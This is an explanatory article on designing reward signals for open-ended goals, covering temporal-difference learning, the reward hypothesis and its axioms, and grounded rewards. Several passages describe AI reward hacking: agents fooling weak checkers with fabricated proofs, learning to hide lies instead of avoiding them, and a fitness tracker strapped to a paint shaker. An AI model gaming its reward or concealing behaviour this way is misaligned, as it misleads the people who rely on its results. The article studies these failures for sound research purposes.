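# Specifying rewards for open-ended goals and turning life goals into reinforcement signals

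## What a reward signal is and why open-ended goals are hard to put into one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing, and its learning algorithm uses that number to change its behaviour. The name comes from psychology. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement is an event that follows a response and makes that response more likely next time. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals and people learn from consequences.

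Reinforcement learning works most smoothly where the reward is obvious, as in a board game with a winner. Goals such as staying healthy or learning a language have no built-in score, so anyone who wants to train an agent towards one, or push themselves towards it, has to invent a score. Researchers disagree about how to do that and whether it is always possible.

### The loop of state, action and reward

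At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and takes an action. One step later, it gets a reward and enters a new state. In the board game Go, the state is the position of the stones, and an action places one more stone. The reward is 0 after every move except the last, which brings +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and it learns by changing its policy to get more reward. Barto stresses that the reward grades the action the agent took but doesn't show which action would have been best. The agent has to find that out by trying different ones.

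This one number still largely determines what a program learns to do. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. If the signs were swapped, so that a loss earned +1 and a win −1, the same training would produce a program that is very good at losing.

The agent tries to increase the return, which is the sum of all its future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

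G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Discounting is the simplest way to keep the sum finite when the loop might run forever. In a game that always ends, γ can be 1. The reward hypothesis is the disputed claim that every goal can be expressed as a return of this kind.

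### How a late reward reaches earlier steps

A Go program may make a hundred moves before it receives any reward other than 0. To learn from the early moves, it needs a value function, a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given state. With a good value function, the agent can reinforce a move before the game ends, because a move that leads to a position of higher value was probably a good one. Barto describes a common design that works this way, the actor-critic architecture. The actor holds the policy, the critic holds the value estimates, and a rise or fall in the critic's estimate serves as an internal reward for the actor.

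The estimates themselves have to come from experience. One method waits until the end, notes the return, and averages over many attempts. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After every step it corrects the old estimate using the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate for the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has reached. The term in brackets is the error, which is how much better things look one step later. The step size α (alpha) sets how much of the error to correct.

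Suppose someone learning Spanish goes through three stages: evening classes, conversation with native speakers, and then the first months in Spain. The only reward is a 1 at the end of those months. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

On the first pass, the values of the classes and conversation stay at 0, because leaving either stage brings no reward and leads to a stage whose value is still 0. The last stage ends with the reward, so its value becomes 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the second pass, conversation leads to a stage now worth 0.5, so its value becomes 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225. On the third pass, the value of the classes becomes 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0] ≈ 0.101.

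| | Classes | Conversation | First months in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many passes | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The classes earn no reward themselves, yet they end up with a value of 0.81 because they lead to conversation, which leads to something that is rewarded. It took three passes for the reward to start affecting their value. A Go program can easily make that many passes, since it can play millions of games, but nobody learns Spanish from scratch three times. Refinements known as eligibility traces speed this up by carrying a reward back over several steps in a single pass, but they don't determine which of those steps deserved it.

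That puzzle is credit assignment, working out which earlier actions deserve reinforcement for a later result. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961, and it has become pressing again now that language models act as agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns, in which the model browses, calls tools or edits code and receives one reward at the end. The crudest training methods give every part of the attempt equal credit. If the attempt fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that aim mainly to divide the credit better.

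The cleanest way to measure an action's effect is to go back to the same situation, take a different action, continue under the same conditions and compare the results. When nobody can go back, the record alone may not be enough, which Zhang proves with a small constructed case that can be adapted to Spanish lessons. A learner goes to class on days when she is fresh and watches Spanish television on days when she is tired. She learns something every day, and her diary records the activity and the result but not how tired she was. Two explanations fit the diary equally well. If classes work on any day and television works only when she is tired, classes are better on average. If television works on any day and classes work only when she is fresh, television is better. More diary entries of the same kind would not show which explanation is right; she would have to go to class tired once in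 a while and see what happened.

### Learning Spanish well enough to live in Spain

An open-ended goal has no final state that completes it, many acceptable outcomes, and standards that may change as someone pursues it. "Learn Spanish well enough to live in Spain" is a modest example. Many people achieve it, but nobody can write down its reward the way one can for Go.

A game of Go ends and somebody counts the points, but a resident of Valencia whose goal is to live in Spanish has to keep doing it, so there is no natural moment to give the +1. Official diplomas in Spanish do exist. The Instituto Cervantes (2025), Spain's public institute for the language, offers six under the name DELE, one for each level of the common European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2, the highest. But a C2 diploma certifies what someone could do on the day of the exam, and five years in an English-speaking office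 will wear much of that ability away.

One could instead give a small reward for every month that goes well, as engineers do for a controller that has to keep a machine running, but then one has to define "well". A waiter in Málaga who talks fast but cannot spell and a retired translator who reads novels but dreads the telephone are both living in Spain, with different language skills. Institutions also set different standards. Spain asks nationality applicants for a DELE at level A2 or higher, which the Universidad de Burgos describes as proof of basic knowledge of the language, along with a separate test on the constitution and Spanish society. The US State Department wants its diplomats to reach "Professional Working Proficiency", a much higher level. The Instituto Cervantes has a special A2 exam for nationality applicants who cannot read or write, since the ordinary one tests reading.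 A reward has to be a single number, so whoever designs it must decide how much spelling counts relative to talking on the telephone. Barto mentions the usual method, a weighted sum of several criteria, but that still requires a way to set the weights.

The reward for a long-term goal can also take years to arrive. The State Department's Foreign Service Institute (FSI), which has taught languages to diplomats for 70 years, estimates that Spanish takes about 24 weeks and places it in a band of 600 to 750 class hours. At four hours a week, 600 hours take 150 weeks, or nearly three years. If each day is one step and the discount factor γ is 0.999, a reward of 1 on day 1,050 is worth 0.35 on the first day, which is probably enough to get someone to class. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 0.00003, less than an evening on the sofa with a reward of 0.001. Both discount factors seem to represent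 patience, and the goal itself gives no basis for choosing between them.

A language learner's idea of success changes as she improves. As a beginner, she might picture living in Spain as being able to order lunch. Two years later she orders lunch without thinking, but it bothers her that she cannot follow a joke or complain to the electricity company in the right tone. She could not have set that standard at the start because she did not know it existed. A reward fixed on the first day would keep rewarding her for ordering lunch. If she can revise the reward every month, however, she can also lower the standard whenever she is tired.

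The steps toward an open-ended goal are also hard to list. The rules of Go let a program list every legal move, at most 361 placements and a pass, but there is no such list for learning Spanish beyond the first textbook. A flatmate who spoke no English, or a long quarrel over a deposit, may have made the difference for a particular person, and neither would have appeared in a plan made in advance. A designer who rewards steps can reward only the ones they thought of.

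### Three jobs

Turning an open-ended goal into a working reward involves defining success, assigning credit to the steps that led to it, and producing an agent that has that result as its goal. A method can do one of these very well without addressing the others, and many arguments about rewards arise because people have different ones in mind.

Success at an open-ended goal is hard to define because the goal has no end point, allows many good outcomes, and is judged by a standard that changes. In practice, people fall back on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The DELE exam is one such proxy. According to Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2015), the government made it the language test for nationality because its objective criteria overcome differences of interpretation. Applicants have good reason to prefer the exam to one official's impression of their accent,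 but it measures only part of the goal.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, describes every proxy as a lossy compression of the true goal. The proxy keeps only a few of the many features the goal depends on, so quite different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a weak checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The survey defines the proxy gap as r* − r̃, where r* is what the designer wants and r̃ is the proxy. The size of this gap matters less than whether the proxy ranks outcomes in the right order. A speaking exam that marked everybody ten points too low would still rank the candidates correctly, and an agent that tried to raise its mark would still be trying to speak better.

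Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A learner who gives herself a point for each lesson she finishes in a phone app, then repeats the easiest lesson thirty times, has hacked her own reward. Under a formal test from Skalse and colleagues, which appears in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a proxy reward is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The app points were therefore hackable even while she used them honestly, which is why a proxy can look sound for a long time. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early in training, but the two diverge under strong optimisation, when the agent reaches kinds of behaviour that the measure was never tested on. Goodhart's law is the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure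 when it becomes a target.

Value functions and temporal-difference updates pass credit for an outcome back to the steps that led to it, and this problem has had most of the attention. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* estimates, no doubt with some exaggeration, that a few paragraphs of a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook cover what the reward should be and the rest covers how to maximise it. Open-ended goals are difficult because the outcome takes a long time to arrive and nobody can list the steps towards it. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps. This makes learning easier, but each added reward is another proxy that the agent may pursue for its own sake.

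Even with a perfect reward, there would remain the job of getting the learner to want the result, meaning that it keeps pursuing the result when circumstances change or the rewards stop. A pupil whose teacher praises every correct sentence may come to want to speak Spanish, or she may come to want to be correct. Her behaviour in the classroom would look the same either way. In a shop in Seville, though, a pupil who wants to speak Spanish would stumble through a conversation, while one who wants to be correct would point at the cheese to avoid making a mistake. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained agent, once in use, pursues a goal at odds with the one its training encoded. Unlike reward hacking, this can happen even when the reward itself is not at fault.

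Sometimes the jobs overlap. The same essay on reward design compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are identical as reward signals, even though the first sounds wise and the second foolish, because a lie can be penalized only when somebody detects it. A designer who meant to punish lying has defined success badly without noticing, and the agent may learn either to be honest or to hide things better.

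### The programmer and the person

A programmer training an agent and a person trying to motivate themselves face the same problem. A learner who promises herself a weekend in Granada after fifty lessons has defined a reward function, and she can get it wrong in the same ways a programmer can.

People face an extra difficulty, which Juechems and Summerfield call the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?* Nothing in ordinary life provides points as a video game does. The taste of an apple arrives through the senses like any other observation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They propose extending an old theory of hunger and thirst, in which the body has a desired state and a present state, and an action's reward is how much it reduces the distance between them. For a thirsty monkey in a laboratory, that reduction is equivalent to the volume of water the experimenter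 would record as the reward. They suggest that people also form set points for things like financial stability or professional status, and try to keep all of them in balance.

This explains well enough how a person can be drawn to a goal that brings no outside reward, but it is less helpful for building a reward signal. A person can feel how thirsty she is, but she has no comparable measure of how far her Spanish is from the Spanish she needs, and the level she wants to reach changes as she learns. To reward herself for getting closer, she still has to define success.

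A programmer can also fix a badly chosen reward by changing it, wiping the agent's memory and restarting the training. The learner can't start over this way. She also controls her own reward, so nothing stops her from going to Granada after lesson twelve.

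## The view that any goal can be written as a reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, proposed that all our goals and purposes amount to maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Taha quotes this idea, known as the reward hypothesis, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. A scalar is a single number, and the expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If Sutton is right, some reward captures the goal "learn Spanish well enough to live in Spain", just as one captures winning at Go, and the only difficulty is finding it.

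Engineering practice gives the hypothesis considerable support. To teach a robot to leave a maze quickly, an engineer can subtract 1 point for every step it spends inside. A robot that collects empty cans can earn a point per can and lose several when its battery runs flat. Neither reward specifies how to search. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, add that a person can supply the reward through a thumbs-up or a survey. That would cover goals that people can recognise but not easily define, such as speaking good Spanish, without requiring a formula.

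Silver, Sutton and colleagues are better known for the bolder claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. A squirrel that only wants to be less hungry has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location, although it isn't rewarded for remembering. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, yet it discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. In a rich enough environment, the choice of reward may hardly matter to whether intelligence develops, because even an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might end up studying the tides or starting a company to collect more.

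This idea is attractive for open-ended goals because the designer would not have to foresee the Spanish flatmate or the quarrel over the deposit. However, Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also distinguish their claim from Sutton's. A pebble collector might become very clever without being of any use to someone who wants to learn Spanish, so it still matters whether her own goal can be written as a reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues, objecting to the use of a single number as the reward.

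### Ranking histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold.

This view starts with histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. For example, a teacher asks a question, the learner answers, the teacher frowns, and the learner tries again. Because life involves chance, a person compares lotteries over histories, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. On this view, a goal is a ranking of these lotteries. A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B means A is better, and A ∼ B means they tie. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

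The ranking does not depend on the environment, but comparing policies does, because following a policy in a particular environment produces a lottery over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its lottery always ranks at least as high. This covers goals that never finish, such as continuing to live one's life in Spanish, as well as goals with a deadline.

Four conditions on the ranking come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

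| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The person can rank any two lotteries, ties included |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | The ranking never goes round in a circle |
| Independence | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both sides leaves the ranking alone |
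| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle |

Together they turn a ranking into a number. Suppose that in the learner's best history, A, she is at home in Valencia, in her worst, C, she gives up after the first textbook, and in a middling one, B, she passes an exam and never moves. Give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some probability p at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain. If p is 0.7, B has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets her swap B for that gamble inside any larger lottery, so the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its histories:

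u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility exists exactly when the ranking satisfies the four axioms. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

This nearly establishes Sutton's view. If the reward for each step is the change in utility it brings, u(history with the step) − u(history without it), the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard reinforcement learning methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

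### What the condition on time adds

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the step t followed by the lottery A. Every step t must have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B

q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ∼ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A, where q = 1/(1 + γ(t))

This is hard to read because it uses nothing but rankings of lotteries. In utilities it becomes

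u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step t before any two futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). Suppose a year in Seville is worth 10, a year at home is worth 4, and γ is 0.9 for a term of evening classes. Then classes followed by Seville must be worth 5.4 more than classes followed by home. The order of the two futures stays the same whether the classes are delightful or tedious.

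The theorem now takes only a line or two. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let the reward for a step be the utility of that step alone, r(t) = u(t). Then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this equation repeatedly gives the return, except that the discount may differ from step to step. A ranking satisfies the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward with such a discount reproduces it.

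The ranking determines the reward, up to a choice of unit, and the discount. A complete ranking of histories would therefore settle the choice between γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, which looked arbitrary for the learner of Spanish. It might also require different discounts at different steps. The result also applies to a designer who ranks what she herself observes and passes the numbers to a separate agent.

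### A life goal against the axioms

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people's choices often break the rules of rational preference. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it. This is a good answer when people break the rules by mistake, but it is less helpful when someone considers an axiom carefully and decides not to follow it.

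The completeness axiom requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, a woman has to choose between a post in Valencia and staying near her ailing father, and she cannot rank one above the other. If she were indifferent, an extra 100 euros a month in Valencia would decide the matter. It doesn't, so her preferences violate the axiom. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make the same objection in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. A defender of the axiom can answer that the woman will have to choose anyway, and that her choice will reveal a ranking. But if she chooses because the post needs an answer by Friday, she may be doing little more than guessing, and a reward based on her choice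 would treat the guess as a settled preference.

Continuity fails for a parent who refuses to gamble with a child's safety. Let A be an afternoon at the beach with the child safe, B an afternoon at home with the child safe, and C the child's death. The axiom requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. The parent rejects every gamble with any chance of C, and a certainty of A doesn't qualify either, since the beach is better than home. Still, parents do drive their children to the beach, which carries some risk of death. If a parent would accept a risk of up to 1 in 10 million for the outing, and home has a utility of 0 and the beach 1, then the child's death has a utility of about −10 million. Many parents who hate the question probably act as if they had assigned a finite utility like this, so their refusal is weaker evidence against continuity than it seems.

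Someone who always puts safety first and uses the beach only to break ties has a lexicographic ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, except in degenerate cases such as two aims that always agree. They also prove that whenever one Markov reward can replace several, a weighted sum of those rewards can too. A single Markov reward therefore generally can't express a rule such as "do as well as possible on whichever of my aims is going worst".

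The independence axiom can conflict with fairness, as an old puzzle in economics shows. A father has one place on a school exchange and two children who want it equally. Giving it to Ana (A) is as good as giving it to Bruno (B), so A ∼ B. Under independence, mixing each side half and half with B preserves this indifference, so ½A + ½B ∼ B. Tossing a coin is then no better than giving the place to Bruno. Most fathers would prefer to toss the coin, because it gives Ana a fair chance.

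The usual defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Bruno goes because he won the toss" and "Bruno goes because his father said so" are different histories, so independence no longer forces a tie. Bowling and colleagues could use this defence, since a toss that the father sees is an observation and therefore part of the history. But if we can split an outcome in two whenever a preference violates the axiom, the axiom rules out very few preferences.

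Limits on averages are harder to remove by redescribing the problem. Bowling and colleagues give a small example whose numbers fit a learner who wants to spend as much time in Spain as she can without losing money on average. A month in Spain brings 1 unit of progress and costs 1 unit of savings, while a month of overtime adds 1 unit of savings but brings no progress. Going to Spain for certain would violate her rule, so she prefers to toss a coin between Spain and overtime, which breaks even on average.

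Now suppose there is a 50% chance that her employer makes her work overtime, regardless of her plans. "Go to Spain if I'm free" then breaks even and brings ½ a unit of progress on average, while "toss a coin if I'm free" brings ¼. She now prefers the plan she ranked lower before, which violates independence. Under her rule, she also plans to go if she is free but should not go once she learns that she is free. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to accept that her best action should depend on an overtime month that never happened, and here the defender can reasonably blame the rule.

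The axiom on time, temporal γ-indifference, is hard to reconcile with changes in what a person values. Someone may prefer a career in Madrid to life in a quiet town, but know that she will prefer the town if she has a child. Her ranking of whole histories is coherent, but it violates the axiom because one step, the birth, reverses the order of the futures that follow it. She can fix this by including "has a child" in every later observation. A change she cannot foresee is harder to handle. As a beginner she wanted to order lunch, and as an advanced speaker she wants to follow jokes, so her ranking has changed. The theorem gives her a reward for each ranking but no way to choose between them.

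### Always moving in the same direction

Two years before that theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked a narrower question, in which the environment and its states are given in advance. A designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. She can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that leaves some pairs unranked, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. With a ranking of trajectories she can ask Bob, for example, to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or at least get to a halfway point in under twenty. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

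One of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the walker's position. A version with two junctions is small enough to check by hand. The walker turns left or right at the first junction and again at the second, and the state is the junction it has reached. Let the rewards for turning left and right be L₁ and R₁ at the first junction and L₂ and R₂ at the second, without discounting.

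| Policy | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | L₁ + L₂ | Yes |
| Right, then right | R₁ + R₂ | Yes |
| Left, then right | L₁ + R₂ | No |
| Right, then left | R₁ + L₂ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of the four numbers can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Such failures are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets for which no reward made exactly the policies in the set optimal.

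The reply is to add the direction of the first turn to the state at the second junction, so that a reward of 1 for repeating that turn expresses the task. Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the axiom on time, since the better turn at the second junction depends on the first. They also discuss another kind of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate those policies, but they produce identical histories, so there is little reason to prefer one.

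A richer state also lets a reward express risk aversion. Skalse and Abate consider someone who prefers a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that a Markov reward on the original states cannot in general express this kind of preference, whereas Silver and colleagues list risk aversion among the things a reward can represent. Both are right if the state can include more information. For example, if the state includes the running total of points, each reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. The certain 5 points are then worth 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of 3.32, or 1.66.

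Even with memory of its whole history, an agent cannot be given a reward that captures the instruction "always be able to return to where you started", which Skalse and Abate call a modal task. Two people may live through the same year in Valencia, one free to go home at any time and the other not. If they saw and did the same things, no ranking of histories can favour the life of the person who could leave. A designer could add "can still get home" to the state, but she would first have to know which situations allow it.

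Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, had drawn the conclusion in their title from the same three classes of task: several objectives, risk aversion and modal instructions. The conclusion holds if the states are fixed, but Sutton's sentence does not limit the signal in that way. Removing the limit means there is more to learn. The walker needs to remember only one turn, but a reward that depended on the whole record of twenty turns would have over a million cases. Another option is to use several rewards instead of a single number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that this requires giving up at least one axiom.

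### "Three Dogmas" and the answers to it

*Three Dogmas* groups the reward hypothesis with two other habits of the field, studying environments more than agents and treating learning as a search that stops once it finds a solution. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want to drop those two habits. Dropping the second would suit a language learner, who is never finished learning. They are less critical of the reward hypothesis, and concede that it isn't really a dogma. They ask researchers to know what the five axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing a goal.

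Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the Bowling theorem but argue that it does not cover living things. They grant that having many drives is not itself an obstacle, since a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number. But temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so a drive often means staying within a limit rather than maximising a quantity. When average risk must stay under a limit, the best policy may be to forage on a random half of occasions. As with the learner's savings rule, a single reward cannot make this random policy strictly best, because some policy without randomness is always optimal.

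Their case against completeness is less convincing. They argue that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and that there is no fact about which is better. But completeness concerns a single agent's preferences, and neither the grass nor the grasshopper has to rank the two. Even a criterion of survival alone satisfies the axiom, because it ranks all histories in which an organism survives as equal to one another and above all the rest.

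The advice to enrich the state also assumes that somebody knows what to put in it. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that the goal determines what belongs in the state. To someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there are the same. Once she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her café from those that don't. On this view, the state and the reward both come from the goal, so a designer cannot fix the state before looking for a reward. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further, arguing that the reward function should be eliminated because maximising reward makes an agent's plans impossible to interpret.

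Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics. They treat a reward as notation, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank every policy alike. They compare eleven notations for goals, from Markov rewards to small programs that compute rewards, and find that most can express more than a Markov reward can. Markov rewards remain popular because they make computation easy. Even two notations with the same meaning can differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to roughly the same evenings, but the second is easier to plan from because it is easier to start with a dish than with a list of restaurants to avoid.

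### A reward that exists and a reward someone can write down

Sutton's hypothesis is easy to satisfy if Alice already knows the exact policy she wants, because she can reward Bob for every action that matches it. Skalse and Abate observe that this works for any fixed policy that involves no randomness, and that it makes the question rather trivial. The learner of Spanish would get a point each time she acted as an ideal learner would in her place, which helps only someone who already knows what an ideal learner would do.

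More usefully, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or determines that none exists. They tried it on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a slippery floor that sent 35% of moves sideways. Alice wanted Bob to be extremely careful near the fire. With the algorithm's reward, a standard learning program quickly found one of the policies she had in mind. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

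The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and of the policies Alice would accept, which nobody has for a life in Spain. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore have to know where Bob will end up before she can write a reward. Choosing reward values is difficult even for a household robot, and they quote an earlier paper on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

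Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from a person's preferences. It sorts the possible steps from worst to best, then finds, for each step, the gamble between the worst and best that the person considers equally good. A learner with only 10 actions and 100 observations has 1,000 kinds of step. The algorithm must also consider each step done twice in a row, so it has about 2,000 items to sort. Sorting them takes roughly 22,000 comparisons. Finding the probability for each gamble to within a tenth of a percent takes about ten more questions per item, or another 20,000.

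A typical question would be whether she would rather have a dull lesson for certain, or an 83% chance of the best conversation of her life and a 17% chance of the worst. If she answered all such questions consistently, her answers would, by the theorem, define a reward. But she would have to answer as a beginner, before she knew what it is like to miss a joke. Designers usually avoid these questions and get the numbers during training from a judge or from measured consequences in the world.

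## The view that rewards should come from measured consequences

A coach can grade a training plan by reading it, or by waiting two months to see whether the client gets fitter. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers of language models have relied too heavily on the first kind of grade. They call a reward "human prejudgement" if an expert gives it after looking at an action but before anyone knows its effects. They want to replace it with grounded rewards, which a program computes from what happens in the world after the action.

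### Why advance judgement limits an agent

Suppose an agent writes training plans and an expert scores them. The agent writes an unusual plan that would work better than anything in the textbooks, but the expert gives it 3 out of 10. The agent learns to stop writing such plans, and nobody finds out that this one would have worked. More training only makes the agent better at writing what the expert already likes. Silver and Sutton call this an impenetrable ceiling on performance. They add that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by running experiments.

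Their best evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs a computer can check, started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by Huang and Lin from a firm that has invested in Silver's new company, reports that a Go program that learned without any human games raised its rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000.

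Both results show that a program can go beyond its human examples. They are weaker evidence about human ratings, because the earlier Go program, too, learned from wins and losses rather than from an expert's opinion of its moves. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones whose rewards seem ill-defined.

A grounded reward can still come from a person. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is measuring a consequence, while a pastry chef who only reads the recipe is prejudging the cake. A user can also report how tired she is after exercise or how much her head hurts.

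For language learning, Silver and Sutton suggest using exam results as the reward. A tutor that taught Spanish entirely through soap operas would then earn full reward if its pupils passed the DELE, a Spanish proficiency exam, even if teachers disapproved of the method. But the examiners still decided in advance what counts as good Spanish. The tutor could therefore find better ways to prepare pupils for the exam, but not a better idea of what it means to speak Spanish.

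### Turning a user's request into a number

Many measurements could serve as rewards, including heart rates, sales, error rates, exam marks and carbon dioxide levels. *Reward is enough* argues that even one such signal might be enough to produce intelligence, but an agent trained to maximize a single signal would not do what each user asks. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that is a neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user types "improve my fitness", the network might compute that number from her heart rate, sleep duration and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use her exam results.

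The user can then say how satisfied she is, and her answers adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. If w stands for the network's adjustable settings and R_w for the reward they produce, one can write it like this:

Lower level: π(w) is the policy with the highest return under R_w.

Upper level: choose w so that the user is as satisfied as possible with π(w).

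The lower level does most of the learning because a fitness tracker can supply thousands of readings a week, while the user might give only one rating. If she is unhappy with a month of long walks, the upper level could give steps less weight in the reward and sleep more, and the agent would start learning again under the new reward.

Since results can take months, Silver and Sutton also want the agent to build a model of the world that predicts them. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would estimate its effect on the user's heart rate and sleep. Some steps may make things worse at first but help in the long run. A reward given only after the advice has taken effect can reinforce such steps, whereas an expert who dislikes the first week's results might rate them poorly.

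### A fitness reward with weights

Silver and Sutton do not give a formula, but a made-up one shows what the network might produce for a particular user. Let her daily reward be

R = 0.5 × (steps in thousands) + (hours of sleep) + 0.2 × (70 − resting heart rate)

Each term looks sensible because people who walk more, sleep enough and have a slower resting pulse are often healthier. The table gives the reward for five kinds of day. The last comes from Byrnes (2025), who points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker.

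| What the user does | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Resting heart rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives as she did before | 8,000 | 7 | 66 | 11.8 |
| Swims regularly, leaving the tracker in a locker | 7,000 | 7.5 | 62 | 12.6 |
| Takes sleeping pills and stays in bed | 3,000 | 10.5 | 66 | 12.8 |
| Walks for hours on an inflamed knee | 16,000 | 7 | 66 | 15.8 |
| Sits at home while the tracker is on the shaker | 60,000 | 7 | 66 | 37.8 |

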